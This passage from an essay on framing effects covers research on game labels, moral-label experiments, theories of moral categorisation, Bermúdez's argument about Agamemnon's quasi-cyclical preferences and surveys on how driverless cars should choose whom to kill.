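In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) studied penalties in social dilemmas, where each person gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. Pollution is an example, since each firm saves money by polluting but all suffer from the dirty air. In two studies, people cooperated less under a weak system of penalties than under no penalties.

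Self-interest can't explain this. Suppose a filter costs a firm $100,000 to run, and switching it off carries a 5% chance of a $200,000 fine. The expected fine is $10,000, so switching the filter off still saves the firm $90,000 on average, compared with $100,000 if there were no fine. A manager who cared only about money would pollute in both cases, and one who weighed money against conscience should pollute slightly less once there is a fine.

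Tenbrunsel and Messick's second study suggests that the penalty tended to make people see the decision as a business one instead of an ethical one. A manager who sees an ethical decision asks whether it is wrong to pollute, while one who sees a business decision compares $10,000 with $100,000 and switches off the filter. On this account, a heavy fine could restore cooperation, but only because polluting would no longer be profitable.

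A penalty changes the consequences of the choice, so its effect isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. The evidence about how people saw the decision also has another possible explanation, since anyone who has chosen to pollute has a reason to call it a business decision.

Expectations about how others will behave might also explain the result. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* reviews research showing that penalties undermine people's trust in each other. A manager who sees that the authorities have to threaten firms may conclude that her competitors will pollute, and stop running her own filter even though she still cares about clean air as much as before. But penalties don't always backfire. Other research on environmental policy has found that people feel guiltier about failing to cooperate when a formal penalty exists.

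Weber, Kopelman and Messick suggest a more general account in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, in which people in a dilemma ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A penalty or a label changes what "a situation like this" refers to. This is plausible, but the question does not separate expectations from values, because what a person does in a situation depends on both what is usual and what is right.

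### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

The most famous experiment on labels changed only the name of a prisoner's dilemma. In the version of this game that Capraro and Rand (2018) used in *Do the Right Thing*, two strangers each have 10 cents and decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep the money or give it to the other, who receives double. If both give, each ends up with 20 cents, and if both keep, each has 10. If only one gives, that player has nothing and the other has 30. Keeping the money therefore earns a player 10 cents more whatever the other does.

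Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students and Israeli pilots play a prisoner's dilemma with several rounds. They told some players it was called the Wall Street Game and others it was called the Community Game. Players cooperated more in the Community Game, both in the first round and overall. People asked to predict the players' behaviour could not tell cooperators from defectors by reputation, and they expected the name to matter far less than it did.

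The name could have worked in two ways. Suppose a player would feel guilty about keeping her money if the other player handed his over, and that she dislikes the guilt as much as losing g cents. If she thinks the probability that he will hand his over is p, she does better to hand hers over when

$$p \times g > 10$$

If g, how much she minds letting him down, is 20, she cooperates only if p, the probability she gives to his cooperating, is above 0.5. The name "Community Game" might raise p from 0.4 to 0.6, which would make her cooperate although she cares about him no more than before. Or it might leave p at 0.4 and raise g from 20 to 30, which would also make her cooperate, but because she minds letting him down more.

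In *Social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested whether a game's name changes people's desire to cooperate or their expectations of the other player, by removing the uncertainty about what the other player would do. They first confirmed that people cooperate more in a "Community Game" than in a "Stock Market Game". The difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled her own action, and also when the players moved in turn. The second player already knows what the first did, so the name can affect her only by changing her desire to cooperate. The first player still has to guess, but if the name doesn't affect the reply, she has no good reason to let it affect her guess. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the word "Community" does not trigger a desire to cooperate, and that the results fit a change in expectations.

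Other experiments support them. In a dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has no say, so there is nothing to predict. Capraro and Rand list four studies that found no substantial effect of social frames in this game, including one by Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), *Do People Care about Social Context?*

If the game's name works by changing what players expect of each other, people who respond to it are not making a mistake. The name is some evidence of how a stranger will behave, and if both players know the name, their expectations may prove correct. But anyone who read the cooperation rates as a measure of values would wrongly conclude that people value strangers more in one game than in the other, when they only trust them more.

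The effect of the name looks less dependable in later studies. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) describes a repeated game in which people contributed more when it was called the Wall Street Game, the opposite of the original result. The difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the beliefs explanation, though less strongly than removing players' uncertainty about others' choices would, because people who plan to contribute may assume that others will too. Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, found mixed effects of framing on contributions to a common pool. Players' concern for others and their beliefs about others both predicted how much they gave.

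*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* reports that the associations participants bring to a game affect their behaviour much as a label does, so researchers can't avoid such effects by leaving the game unnamed.

### Labels that say which option is right

Capraro and Rand designed a game in which one player chooses between two ways of paying all three players. The other two make no choices, so the chooser's expectations about them cannot matter. Under the equal split, each player gets 13 cents. Under the unequal split, the chooser gets 15 cents, a second player gets 23 and the third gets 13. The unequal split gives up equality for a higher total and leaves nobody worse off.

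Some participants read that choosing the equal split was "to be nice" and choosing the unequal split was "not to be nice". For others, the labels were swapped. In one experiment the labels were "more fair" and "less fair", or "more generous" and "less generous". The table shows the percentage who chose the equal split.

| Experiment | Equal split has the good label | Unequal split has the good label |
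|---|---|---|
| "Nice" (498 people) | 47.2% | 5.6% |
| "Nice", repeated (379 people) | 49.2% | 9.3% |
| "More fair" or "more generous" (263 people) | 55.3% | 22.9% |
| "Nice", repeated again (275 people) | 48.2% | 13.9% |

In the first experiment, changing the label shifted the equal split's Bradley-Terry score by 2.7, more than the 2.2 shift in the original disease problem.

The "nice" instructions also changed the starting amounts. When the equal split was presented as nice, the three people began with unequal amounts, and the chooser could give up 2 cents "to restore equality". When the unequal split was presented as nice, everyone began with 13 cents. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of the label from that of the starting amounts, but the starting amounts probably didn't cause the result. People generally dislike losses and tend to leave things as they are, which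 should have made the equal split less popular when choosing it meant giving up money.

Participants might still have taken the label as a hint about what most people choose. To test this, Capraro and Rand told another 496 people how five earlier participants had chosen. When four of the five had chosen the equal split, 65.9% chose it if it was labelled nice and 11.7% if it wasn't. When four had chosen the unequal split, the figures were 53.6% and 16.2%. The label therefore changed the share choosing the equal split by at least 37 points, while the information about other people changed it by at most about 12.

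The label also changed people's moral judgements. A separate group of 369 people read the rules and said which choice was morally right. When the equal split had the good label, 76.8% picked it, compared with 13.6% when it didn't. By the same reasoning as in the trolley cases, at least 63% of people would have changed their moral verdict with the wording. Behaviour shifted less in the main experiments. Only about half of the participants chose the equal split when it had the good label, perhaps because it cost them 2 cents.

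Capraro and Rand found that generous people tended to choose whichever split was labelled as nice. In their second experiment, participants also played a dictator game. When the equal split was the nice option, those who chose it gave away 40.1% of their money in the dictator game, compared with 18.7% among those who didn't. When the unequal split was the nice option, those who chose the equal split gave 17.2%, compared with 30.0% among those who didn't. Economists often explain generosity by assuming that people care about equality, or about the total paid out, as well as their own earnings, but someone with fixed concerns of this kind would choose the same split under either label. Capraro and Rand infer that generous people want to do the right thing and use the label to judge what that is.

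This interpretation fits the data, but so does a desire for approval. Someone who wants the researchers to think well of her will give more in the dictator game and also pick whichever option they call nice. Capraro and Rand describe their labels as cues from the experimenter and say they set out to study these cues. That is a fair answer to the charge of bias, but it doesn't settle whether people wanted to do right or to win approval, which a designer who hopes to learn people's values needs to know.

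Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, identified two other weaknesses. The unequal split raises the total but also pays the chooser more, so a preference for efficiency is hard to distinguish from selfishness. The nice option also always required the chooser to do something, so people may have just preferred to act. In their refined test, choices still depended heavily on which option the instructions presented as right.

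These results are compatible with those of Ellingsen and colleagues, because "Community Game" describes the other players, while "nice" is a judgement of one of the options. The beliefs explanation works well for the names of games, but it doesn't extend to every label.

Following the "nice" label is harder to defend than following the name of a game, because the name gives players evidence about something they need to know. The label "nice" adds no fact about who gets what, so moral verdicts that change with it are unreliable in the same way as the trolley verdicts. Many participants may have had no settled view about whether equality matters more than the total, in which case their answers reflect the researchers' verdict rather than their own.

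### Rating the same act as moral or as useful

Calling an option "nice" tells people which answer is moral. A milder change is to ask for a moral judgement without suggesting the answer. In *The Importance of Moral Construal* (2012), Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues asked students to rate over a hundred actions, such as recycling and shoplifting, from 1 to 7. The students rated some actions by how morally wrong or right it would be to do them, and others by how good or bad it would be for them personally. After each rating, they said how many other people should do it or, in later experiments, whether everyone should be forbidden or required to do it.

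In the first two experiments, each student rated a given action in only one way. In the third, each student rated every action in both ways, switching unpredictably between them. For half the students in that experiment, the non-moral question was how pleasant the action would be. The table gives the moral figure first in each pair.

| | First experiment (44 people) | Second experiment (66 people) | Third experiment (145 people) |
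|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 4.07, 4.04 | 4.21, 4.27 | 4.19, 4.17 |
| Seconds taken to rate | 3.60, 3.88 | 3.19, 3.39 | 3.66, 3.82 |
| Extremity | 5.85, 5.59 | 5.53, 5.32 | 5.10, 4.64 |
| Strength of link with the rating for everyone | 0.93, 0.83 | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.72, 0.58 |

Students gave moral ratings slightly faster, and what they said about everyone followed their moral ratings more closely than their personal ones. Moral ratings were also more extreme, lying further from the average of all ratings. In the first experiment this difference could have been due to chance, and the moral scale ran from "wrong" to "right" while the personal scale ran from "bad" to "good". Moral ratings were still more extreme in the later experiments, which used the same words for both scales.

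The difference in extremity was small. The researchers squared each rating's distance from the average, which makes the difference look larger. If we take square roots, a typical moral rating in the third experiment was about 2.26 points from the average and a typical non-moral rating about 2.15.

The third experiment shows that people can switch between moral and non-moral judgement of the same act within seconds. An act therefore doesn't have to belong permanently to one category, and a label could determine how someone judges it. These results don't show that people are inconsistent, because "Is it wrong?" and "Is it bad for me?" are different questions. A student can consistently say that shoplifting would benefit her and that it is wrong. The closer link with the rating for everyone also doesn't mean that students wanted to forbid more actions after thinking about morality.

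### Moral judgement as categorisation

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, propose that people make all moral judgements by categorising acts as morally right, morally wrong or not a moral matter. In their theory, people do this with the same mental processes they use to class a banana as a fruit, and they do it while pursuing some goal, so the result depends on the situation.

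McHugh and colleagues compare moral categories with the category of things to pack in a suitcase. A toothbrush belongs to that category only when someone is about to travel, and frequent travellers know what belongs in it without much thought. In the same way, a child who repeatedly hears that hitting is wrong comes to class it as wrong automatically. Hitting and kicking may then merge into a broader category of hurting people. The person's verdicts can then look as if they came from a moral principle, even though the person didn't apply one.

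The situation affects which features of a thing people notice. In one experiment, participants were quicker to confirm that basketballs float after reading about a basketball used when a boat sank than after reading about a worn basketball. They could have worked this out in either case, but only the sinking boat made it relevant. According to the theory, order effects in moral dilemmas arise similarly, because an earlier case draws attention to particular features of the next one. The category-bound comparison behind the punitive awards works differently, because there the category supplies a standard for how severe a harm is.

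Labels can also affect behaviour. McHugh and colleagues describe experiments in which participants could cheat for money. They cheated less when told not to be a "cheater" than when warned against "cheating". People seem to mind doing a bad thing less than being a bad person. This change in behaviour doesn't show whether they thought cheating was any worse.

The theory also predicts moral dumbfounding, in which people insist that something is wrong but can't say why. It usually concerns harmless taboos, such as incest between consenting adults. People learn to class these acts as wrong without discussing them, so they don't learn the reasons. McHugh and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, found dumbfounding in Chinese and Indian samples and in a mixed sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa.

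A rival theory holds that people judge acts wrong when they see someone harming a victim. McHugh and colleagues dispute this, citing three studies of incest judgements with 723 participants. When the researchers counted everyone who agreed with a suggested harm-based reason as seeing harm, 17% of participants still didn't fit the theory, because they either called the act wrong without seeing harm or saw harm without calling it wrong. When the researchers counted only people who had mentioned harm themselves, 55% didn't fit. The 17% figure is the fairer test, because people may perceive a harm that they don't think to mention.

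Ariel James of Comillas Pontifical University proposes instead that people classify an act by checking whether it obeys commands that apply to everyone without conditions. In Van Bavel and colleagues' experiments, people's moral ratings of an act were closely linked to their ratings of whether everyone should do it. This fits James's proposal well, but it also fits McHugh and colleagues' theory, since people usually learn moral verdicts as verdicts about everybody.

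### What would count against the theory

The theory is hard to refute in general. If a judgement stays the same, McHugh and colleagues can say that the person has rehearsed it, and if it changes, they can say that the situation was different. They acknowledge that nobody can recover everything a person has learned, and that the theory doesn't directly predict moral luck or the doctrine of double effect. They suggest that people could pick up the distinction between means and side effects from others who already make it, but that kind of explanation would fit almost any pattern of judgement.

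However, some of the theory's narrower predictions could turn out to be false. People are more willing to push the man in front of the trolley when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. McHugh and colleagues think that foreign words lack the emotional associations of native ones. If so, the effect should shrink among people who have used the language in daily life, but not among people who have only studied it, even to a high standard. If study alone removed the effect, their explanation would be wrong.

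McHugh and colleagues also predict that an act seems a more typical example of wrongdoing if people often meet it and consistently class it as wrong, however severe it is. A professor should find plagiarism a more typical wrong while marking essays than at other times. If such ratings depended only on the amount of harm, that would favour the rival theory. They also predict that a verdict shared by all of a person's social groups should be harder to shift than one on which the groups disagree. They describe the present evidence for their approach as more suggestive than conclusive.

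The experiments on philosophers pose a difficulty for the idea that practice stabilises moral verdicts. Professional ethicists have judged trolley cases many times, yet the order of the cases affected their verdicts about as much as other people's. McHugh and colleagues could reasonably reply that practice stabilises a verdict only if people reach the same one each time, and that philosophers spend much of their time arguing both sides. Testing that reply would require a study that measured how consistently each philosopher had judged such cases before.

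A more direct test would compare how labels affect judgements of familiar and unfamiliar acts. If the theory is right, a label should hardly affect judgements of theft, which most people have classed as wrong all their lives. It should have much more effect on a choice people have never faced, such as how to divide a few cents among three strangers.

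## Agamemnon's choice: whether valuing one act in two ways can be rational

In Capraro and Rand's game, the researchers chose the labels and each player saw only one version. A person can also describe her own choice in two ways, know that both descriptions are accurate, and value it differently under each. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that this can be perfectly rational, and in *Frames and rationality* (2022) he replies to 27 commentaries on his argument.

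His main example comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy, but there is no wind. A prophet tells him that the goddess Artemis is holding it back, and that she will relent only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. If he refuses, he fails his ships and his people. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon has two preferences:

- He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
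- He prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

He also knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Someone has them when she prefers an option under one description to some alternative, prefers that alternative to the same option under another description, and knows that both descriptions fit. Someone with ordinary cyclical preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Bermúdez accepts that those are irrational, because whatever the person picks, there is something she would rather have. He thinks Agamemnon's case is different because Agamemnon prefers obedience to refusal and refusal to murder, but doesn't prefer murder to obedience.

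Description invariance, which Bermúdez calls the extensionality principle, would turn Agamemnon's preferences into a cycle. It requires a preference to stay the same under every correct description, so "murdering his daughter" can replace "following Artemis's will" in the first preference. Agamemnon then prefers the sacrifice to refusing and also prefers refusing to the sacrifice. No Bradley-Terry scores could represent this, since the sacrifice would have to score both above and below refusal. Bermúdez therefore rejects invariance as a general requirement. He argues that people always consider options under some description, so their preferences are always about outcomes described in some way.

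The two descriptions pick out different features of a single act, much as "saving the five" and "killing the one" do in the trolley case, and Agamemnon knows about both features. They also put the act in different categories, one a religious duty and the other a crime. Unlike "200 saved" and "400 die", they are not equivalent, because a man could murder his daughter without any goddess having asked for it.

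### Why a second description might supply a reason

Bermúdez starts from the claim that a description makes one side of a decision stand out and so changes how a person responds to it emotionally. An experiment by Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker supports this. They offered children one treat immediately or a larger reward if they waited. Children told to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds and pretzels as little brown logs waited 13 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for those told to think of the treats as chewy or crunchy.

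Bermúdez then argues that some decisions involve conflicting considerations that no single value covers. A person who deliberates well should be sensitive to every reason that bears on such a decision, and some reasons are hard to appreciate except under a particular description. When Shakespeare's Macbeth thinks of killing King Duncan as bravely taking the throne, he almost loses sight of his duties as Duncan's host and kinsman. To deliberate well, he has to consider the killing both as a brave act and as a breach of those duties, and he may form a different preference under each description. Bermúdez thinks these preferences are rational because the process that produced them is rational.

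The marshmallow experiment supports only the first of these steps. It shows that descriptions change what people want, which nobody in this debate denies, but it does not show that a person should want both things at once.

Bermúdez doesn't extend his defence to the disease problem. People who switch programmes there typically haven't noticed that the two versions are the same, and he thinks they back down when someone points it out. Agamemnon knows from the start that both descriptions are of the same act, and knowing this doesn't change his predicament. Żuradzki thinks Bermúdez concedes too much, since moral reasons such as fairness may also influence choices in the disease problem.

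There must be some limit on which descriptions are acceptable, or a person could justify anything by giving it a flattering name. Bermúdez requires that the descriptions be consistent with each other and that none depend on false beliefs or similarly dubious sources. Dohrn (2024) points out in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?* that "following Artemis's will" meets this requirement only because Bermúdez judges beliefs by the standards of the community, and Agamemnon's whole community believed in prophecy. This standard seems too lenient. If Artemis doesn't exist, only one of Agamemnon's two descriptions of his act is true, even though his community believes the other.

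### What Agamemnon already knows

Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but would have been horrified to marry his mother. His preferences seemed consistent to him because he didn't know that Jocasta was his mother. Once he found out, he could no longer want one and reject the other.

In *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality* (2022), Sarah Fisher objects that Agamemnon can't confine his preferences to outcomes under a description, because he has known all along that both descriptions fit the same outcome. To recognise this, he must already be thinking of the outcome neutrally. He can then ask whether he prefers that outcome, with everything he knows about it, to refusing.

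Fisher's later work suggests almost the reverse of Bermúdez's division between the two kinds of case. In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) argues that anyone applying the principle to real people should consider whether and when those people recognise that two descriptions are alternative descriptions of the same thing. A respondent who reads only the "saved" version of the disease problem has had no chance to recognise this, so she seems to have more excuse than Agamemnon.

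Bermúdez replies that a person can't always step back in this way without losing something. The force of some reasons depends on how the choice is described, and a father who thinks of his daughter's death neutrally, as one of two outcomes, may no longer feel what is terrible about it. This is psychologically believable, but Dohrn asks whether the claim is only that such reasons lose their force, or that a person who lets them lose it has made a mistake. The answer seems to vary with the case. Macbeth loses nothing that should have counted if he steps back and his ambition fades, but Agamemnon loses a great deal if he steps back and stops caring that Iphigenia is his child. Telling these cases apart requires a judgement about which reasons deserve weight, and that judgement can't be drawn from either description.

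### Preferences about one side of a choice

Other critics think Agamemnon has no conflicting preferences to explain. Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, compares him with someone who prefers coffee to tea, all else being equal. That person can consistently choose tea when the coffee is watery and overpriced. Agamemnon likewise prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter, all else being equal. But all else is not equal here, and Lau supposes that it is rational for him to kill her once he takes everything into account. Weisel and Zultan (2022) similarly argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes, which people routinely trade off against each other.

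Suppose that keeping the alliance together counts 8 in favour of the sacrifice, that Iphigenia's death counts 10 against it, and that refusing counts as zero. If Agamemnon thinks only about the alliance, the sacrifice scores 8 against 0 for refusing, so it comes out ahead. If he thinks only about Iphigenia, the sacrifice scores −10, so refusing comes out ahead. If he counts both, the sacrifice totals −2, so with these numbers he should refuse, however anyone describes the act.

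This is a better account of most everyday conflicts. Bermúdez gives the example of someone who wants a new pipeline for energy independence but opposes it because of the environmental risk. She is more naturally described as seeing an advantage and a disadvantage than as both preferring the pipeline and preferring not to have it. The account also explains how a label can shift people's answers, by making them attend to one aspect and neglect the other. Such a shift would be a mistake, because the neglected aspect still counts towards the option's overall value.

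However, the sum works only if the two numbers exist and can be added, and Bermúdez can fairly say that finding them was the hard part.

### When there is no total

*Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, by Sher and McKenzie, focuses on this gap. Description invariance rests on the assumption that a rational person's preferences are complete, so that for any two options she either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Sher and McKenzie see no good reason to accept this assumption. It would imply, for instance, that everyone has an exact price for every mug, below which they would buy it and above which they wouldn't.

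They distinguish two sources of incomplete preferences, one of which is imprecision. Suppose Agamemnon is sure only that Iphigenia's death counts for between 6 and 10. The total for the sacrifice is then between +2 and −2, so his values don't determine whether he should go ahead. If he goes ahead under one description and refuses under another, neither choice is worse by his own standards.

The other source is conflict, where a person accepts two ways of ranking her options but has no principle for combining them. Sher and McKenzie use Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. He can rank the options as a son or as a citizen, and he accepts both rankings when nothing else is at stake. Agamemnon faces the same kind of conflict, because he can rank his options as a father or as a commander. Here Sher and McKenzie agree with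 Bermúdez that a rational person has to enter into both points of view to understand what she is deciding. They think she completes her preferences by choosing.

In *Competing reasons, incomplete preferences, and framing effects* (2022), Richard Pettigrew also replaces quasi-cyclical preferences with something more familiar, but his account depends on what "preference" means. If a preference is a judgement about which act is better, then for Agamemnon neither act is better. If it is a disposition to act, Agamemnon has one consistent set of preferences while thinking about Artemis and a different consistent set while thinking about his daughter. He switches back and forth between them and never holds both at once.

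Incompleteness seems the best description of Agamemnon himself. It keeps the convincing part of Bermúdez's argument, that Agamemnon holds both valuations sincerely and would be a worse judge with only one, without requiring him to prefer each of two acts to the other. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge, however, that a full theory would also have to explain which ways of reconciling conflicting values are rational, and that the leading formal models of choice don't help because they assume the values have already been reconciled.

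### Whether anyone can act on both preferences

Dohrn's main objection concerns what preferences are for. He uses the example of Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, because modern readers find it easier to sympathise with him than with a man obeying Artemis. Valjean is living under a false name when another man faces punishment for Valjean's old offences. Valjean can save him only by giving himself up, but a town depends on Valjean's business and charity, as do a sick woman, Fantine, and her child. He spends a night describing the choice to himself in different ways before he turns himself in.

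Dohrn agrees that this is a rational way to deliberate. He calls it input-rationality, because it concerns what goes into a decision. But preferences also have to guide the person to an act, which he calls output-rationality, and quasi-cyclical preferences fail to do this. If Valjean turns himself in, he prefers continuing to serve the town, but if he stays hidden, he prefers something else to that too. Bermúdez himself objects to cyclical preferences for the same reason.

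Valuing one act in two ways might also leave a person open to exploitation. If her choices depended on how the options were described, someone could charge her a dollar to swap one option for another, redescribe them, and charge her another dollar to swap back. Agamemnon is safe from this only because he can't sacrifice Iphigenia more than once.

Bermúdez answers that preferences are states of mind, which choices don't always reveal. Macbeth's remorse, for example, suggests that he still preferred to do his duty to Duncan even as he killed him. Dohrn accepts that people can have preferences they never act on, but he sees no reason to call Macbeth's loyalty a preference rather than a wish. Remorse fits either reading, and Macbeth may also simply have changed his mind afterwards. In correspondence with Dohrn, Bermúdez suggested that people who act on quasi-cyclical preferences may not be acting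 fully consciously, deliberately and voluntarily. That avoids the contradiction, but it seems to weaken his case that they are rational.

Bermúdez's practical examples have a similar weakness. In one, two people are in a car stuck in a snowdrift, and each can dig or stay inside, where it's warm. If both dig, each gets a payoff of 2. If only one digs, the digger gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither digs, both get nothing. A driver who thinks in terms of "I" would most like to stay inside while the other digs. When he thinks in terms of "we", he sees that this is unfair and ranks digging together first. Bermúdez thinks the driver can reasonably hold both rankings, having reached the second by reflecting on fairness. Lau's simpler reading is that the driver hadn't fully considered fairness before and changed his mind once he did.

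Someone tempted by another drink may likewise find it easier to refuse if she thinks of tomorrow's clear head as "having successfully resisted". Lau doubts that thoughts of virtue have much power at such moments, and adds that if resisting has value, the drinker should have counted it from the beginning. Dohrn points out that the technique works only if the new preference replaces the old one, because otherwise she still wants the drink.

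### How a person conceives an act

Almost everyone accepts invariance, which may surprise Kantians and virtue ethicists. Kantians judge an act by its maxim, the principle on which the person acts. In Kant's example, a shopkeeper who charges fair prices because it is good for business acts on a different principle from one who does so because it is right, though their customers pay the same. Virtue ethicists, following Plato and Aristotle, ask what character an act expresses, so a large donation might be generous or vain. In both traditions, a person's preference for an outcome can rationally depend on the maxim or character trait she sees it as expressing.

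These traditions support Bermúdez's claim that a list of physical outcomes leaves out something of moral importance, but they give less support to holding two valuations at once. The shopkeepers have different motives, which any complete description would include. Agamemnon can't acquire a different motive by choosing different words. Stated honestly, his maxim would be something like "I will kill my innocent child if a goddess requires it for a war". That maxim contains both of his descriptions, and a Kantian would make a single judgement of the whole.

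### Whether both valuations survive

Bermúdez and his critics disagree about what to call Agamemnon's state of mind, but agree that it matters whether he sees that both descriptions apply. This suggests that researchers running framing experiments could show a participant both descriptions together, explain that they fit the same option, and ask whether she still holds both valuations. If she gives one up, the wording had misled her by her own standards, and the valuation she keeps is the better guide to her values. If she keeps both, each description may have drawn her attention to something she cares about.

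McKenzie and colleagues came close to running this test. They asked people how lean some ground beef was when its label read "85% lean" and again when it read "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. After seeing the two labels side by side, with an explanation that only the wording differed, 15% of all participants changed an answer, mostly to make the two match. At least two-thirds of those whose ratings had differed therefore kept both ratings. Only another 2% changed an answer after reading arguments for and against treating the labels alike.

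People sometimes keep two valuations without facing a tragic conflict, as they did with ground beef. Some may have been stubborn. Others may have taken the word "fat" as a hint that the beef was fattier than most, which would reveal nothing about their values. The test therefore has to include a question about why the person stands by both answers. Someone in Agamemnon's position could name two things at stake in the act itself, such as his daughter's life and his duty to the fleet.

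Such a reply is much harder to give in the disease problem, where both wordings describe the same 200 survivors and 400 deaths. Yet those who had switched programmes in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues mildly defended doing so, which doesn't quite fit Bermúdez's expectation that they would back down. One of the arguments that failed to persuade participants was much like his own, that one problem can reasonably look different from different perspectives. Bermúdez may still be right that these people had no good reason to switch, but he can't rely on them to admit it.

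## Driverless cars and the answers a survey leaves out

Most questionnaires offer a fixed list of answers, and anyone whose view isn't on the list, such as someone who values one act in two ways, has to pick something else. This problem has affected surveys about driverless cars. Respondents say whom a car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone, and the results depend heavily on whether they can answer that the car shouldn't choose between people at all.

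### The Moral Machine

The largest of these surveys is the Moral Machine, a website that went online in 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report that its visitors, from 233 countries and territories, made 39.61 million decisions. Each dilemma shows a car that will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another group if it swerves. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes.

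Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six attributes: sex, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and the number of lives. The website also varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With about 26 million possible dilemmas, hardly anyone saw the same one twice, so the data can't show how often people would change their answer to an identical question.

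Awad and colleagues measured each preference as the difference between the probabilities of sparing one group and sparing the other. For age the difference was 0.49, which means visitors spared the young over the old about 75% of the time. They also strongly preferred sparing people over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

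Like the percentages behind a Bradley-Terry score, the figure of 0.49 doesn't show how many people prefer to spare the young. It could mean that 49% of visitors always spared the young and the rest ignored age, or that everyone leaned moderately towards the young.

The visitors were also volunteers, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the visitors' answers as decisive, though they think policymakers should know about them. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving had proposed banning distinctions between victims based on personal features such as age, and Awad and colleagues predicted a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child.

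### Turning the votes into decisions

Some of the same researchers had already used the data to build a system that could decide new cases. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) drew on 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They intended it for emergencies in which every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law didn't settle the matter.

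They first fitted a separate model to each person's choices. The model gives every outcome a score by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight:

$$u(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$$

Here the x's describe the outcome, such as how many people die and how old they are, and the β's are that person's weights. The model links scores to choices much as the Bradley-Terry model does, but with a bell curve. Noothigattu and colleagues then averaged everyone's weights into a single set for the whole population. In a new dilemma, the car scores the available outcomes with these weights and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers proved that, under their model, this outcome would also win or tie for first under most common voting rules, so designers don't have to argue about which rule to use.

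Noothigattu and colleagues cite the hope that combining many people's views will cancel out individuals' moral mistakes. This could work for mistakes that differ from person to person. But if a questionnaire biases everyone's answers in the same direction, averaging a million of them will not remove the bias.

A more general objection is that pooled votes don't settle a moral disagreement. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourced values don't provide enough reason to believe a controversial output is right, or enough political legitimacy to impose it.

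### Letting people choose equal treatment

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) tested whether the forced choice had shaped the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program driverless cars. About half had to choose between two groups, for example by killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

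When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose to save women. When they could choose equal treatment instead, 97.9% did, so at most 2.1% wanted the car to save women. For age, 77.3% chose equal treatment, so at most 22.7% wanted the car to favour the young.

However, most of the people who wanted equal treatment must lean towards saving women when they have to choose. If they had tossed a coin, only about 51% of the forced group would have saved women. A person can consistently think a car should ignore sex and still save the woman if forced to choose. Adding a third answer changes what people can choose, so the drop isn't a framing effect in the strict sense, and it doesn't imply that anyone made a mistake.

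But answers to the forced version don't distinguish people who don't mind whether the car considers age from people who object to it. Suppose 77 out of 100 people give age a weight of zero in Noothigattu and colleagues' model, and the other 23 give it a weight of 2 in favour of the young. The average weight is 0.46, and any positive weight is enough to save the younger victim if the victims differ only in age. That would be reasonable if the 77 were indifferent, since only the other 23 would have a preference, but if the 77 object to using age, the system does what most people oppose.

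Bigman and Gray illustrate the objection with race, which the Moral Machine left out. If the survey had forced people to choose between black and white victims, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars.

### How the neutral answer is worded

In their reply to Bigman and Gray's article, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accept that the method can affect the results, but argue that the new survey has its own framing problem. Its first two answers mention killing, while the third mentions only treating lives equally. The third could just as accurately have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

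Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second survey of 843 Americans, they changed the third answer so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this neutral answer, but Awad and colleagues point out that support for it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions.

Even the revised answer doesn't specify what the car should do. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) distinguish impartiality, which only forbids considering certain features, from the rules a car could follow instead. They gave 102 people dilemmas in which the third answer was one of three rules: staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. The table shows how many people chose the neutral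 answer in each survey.

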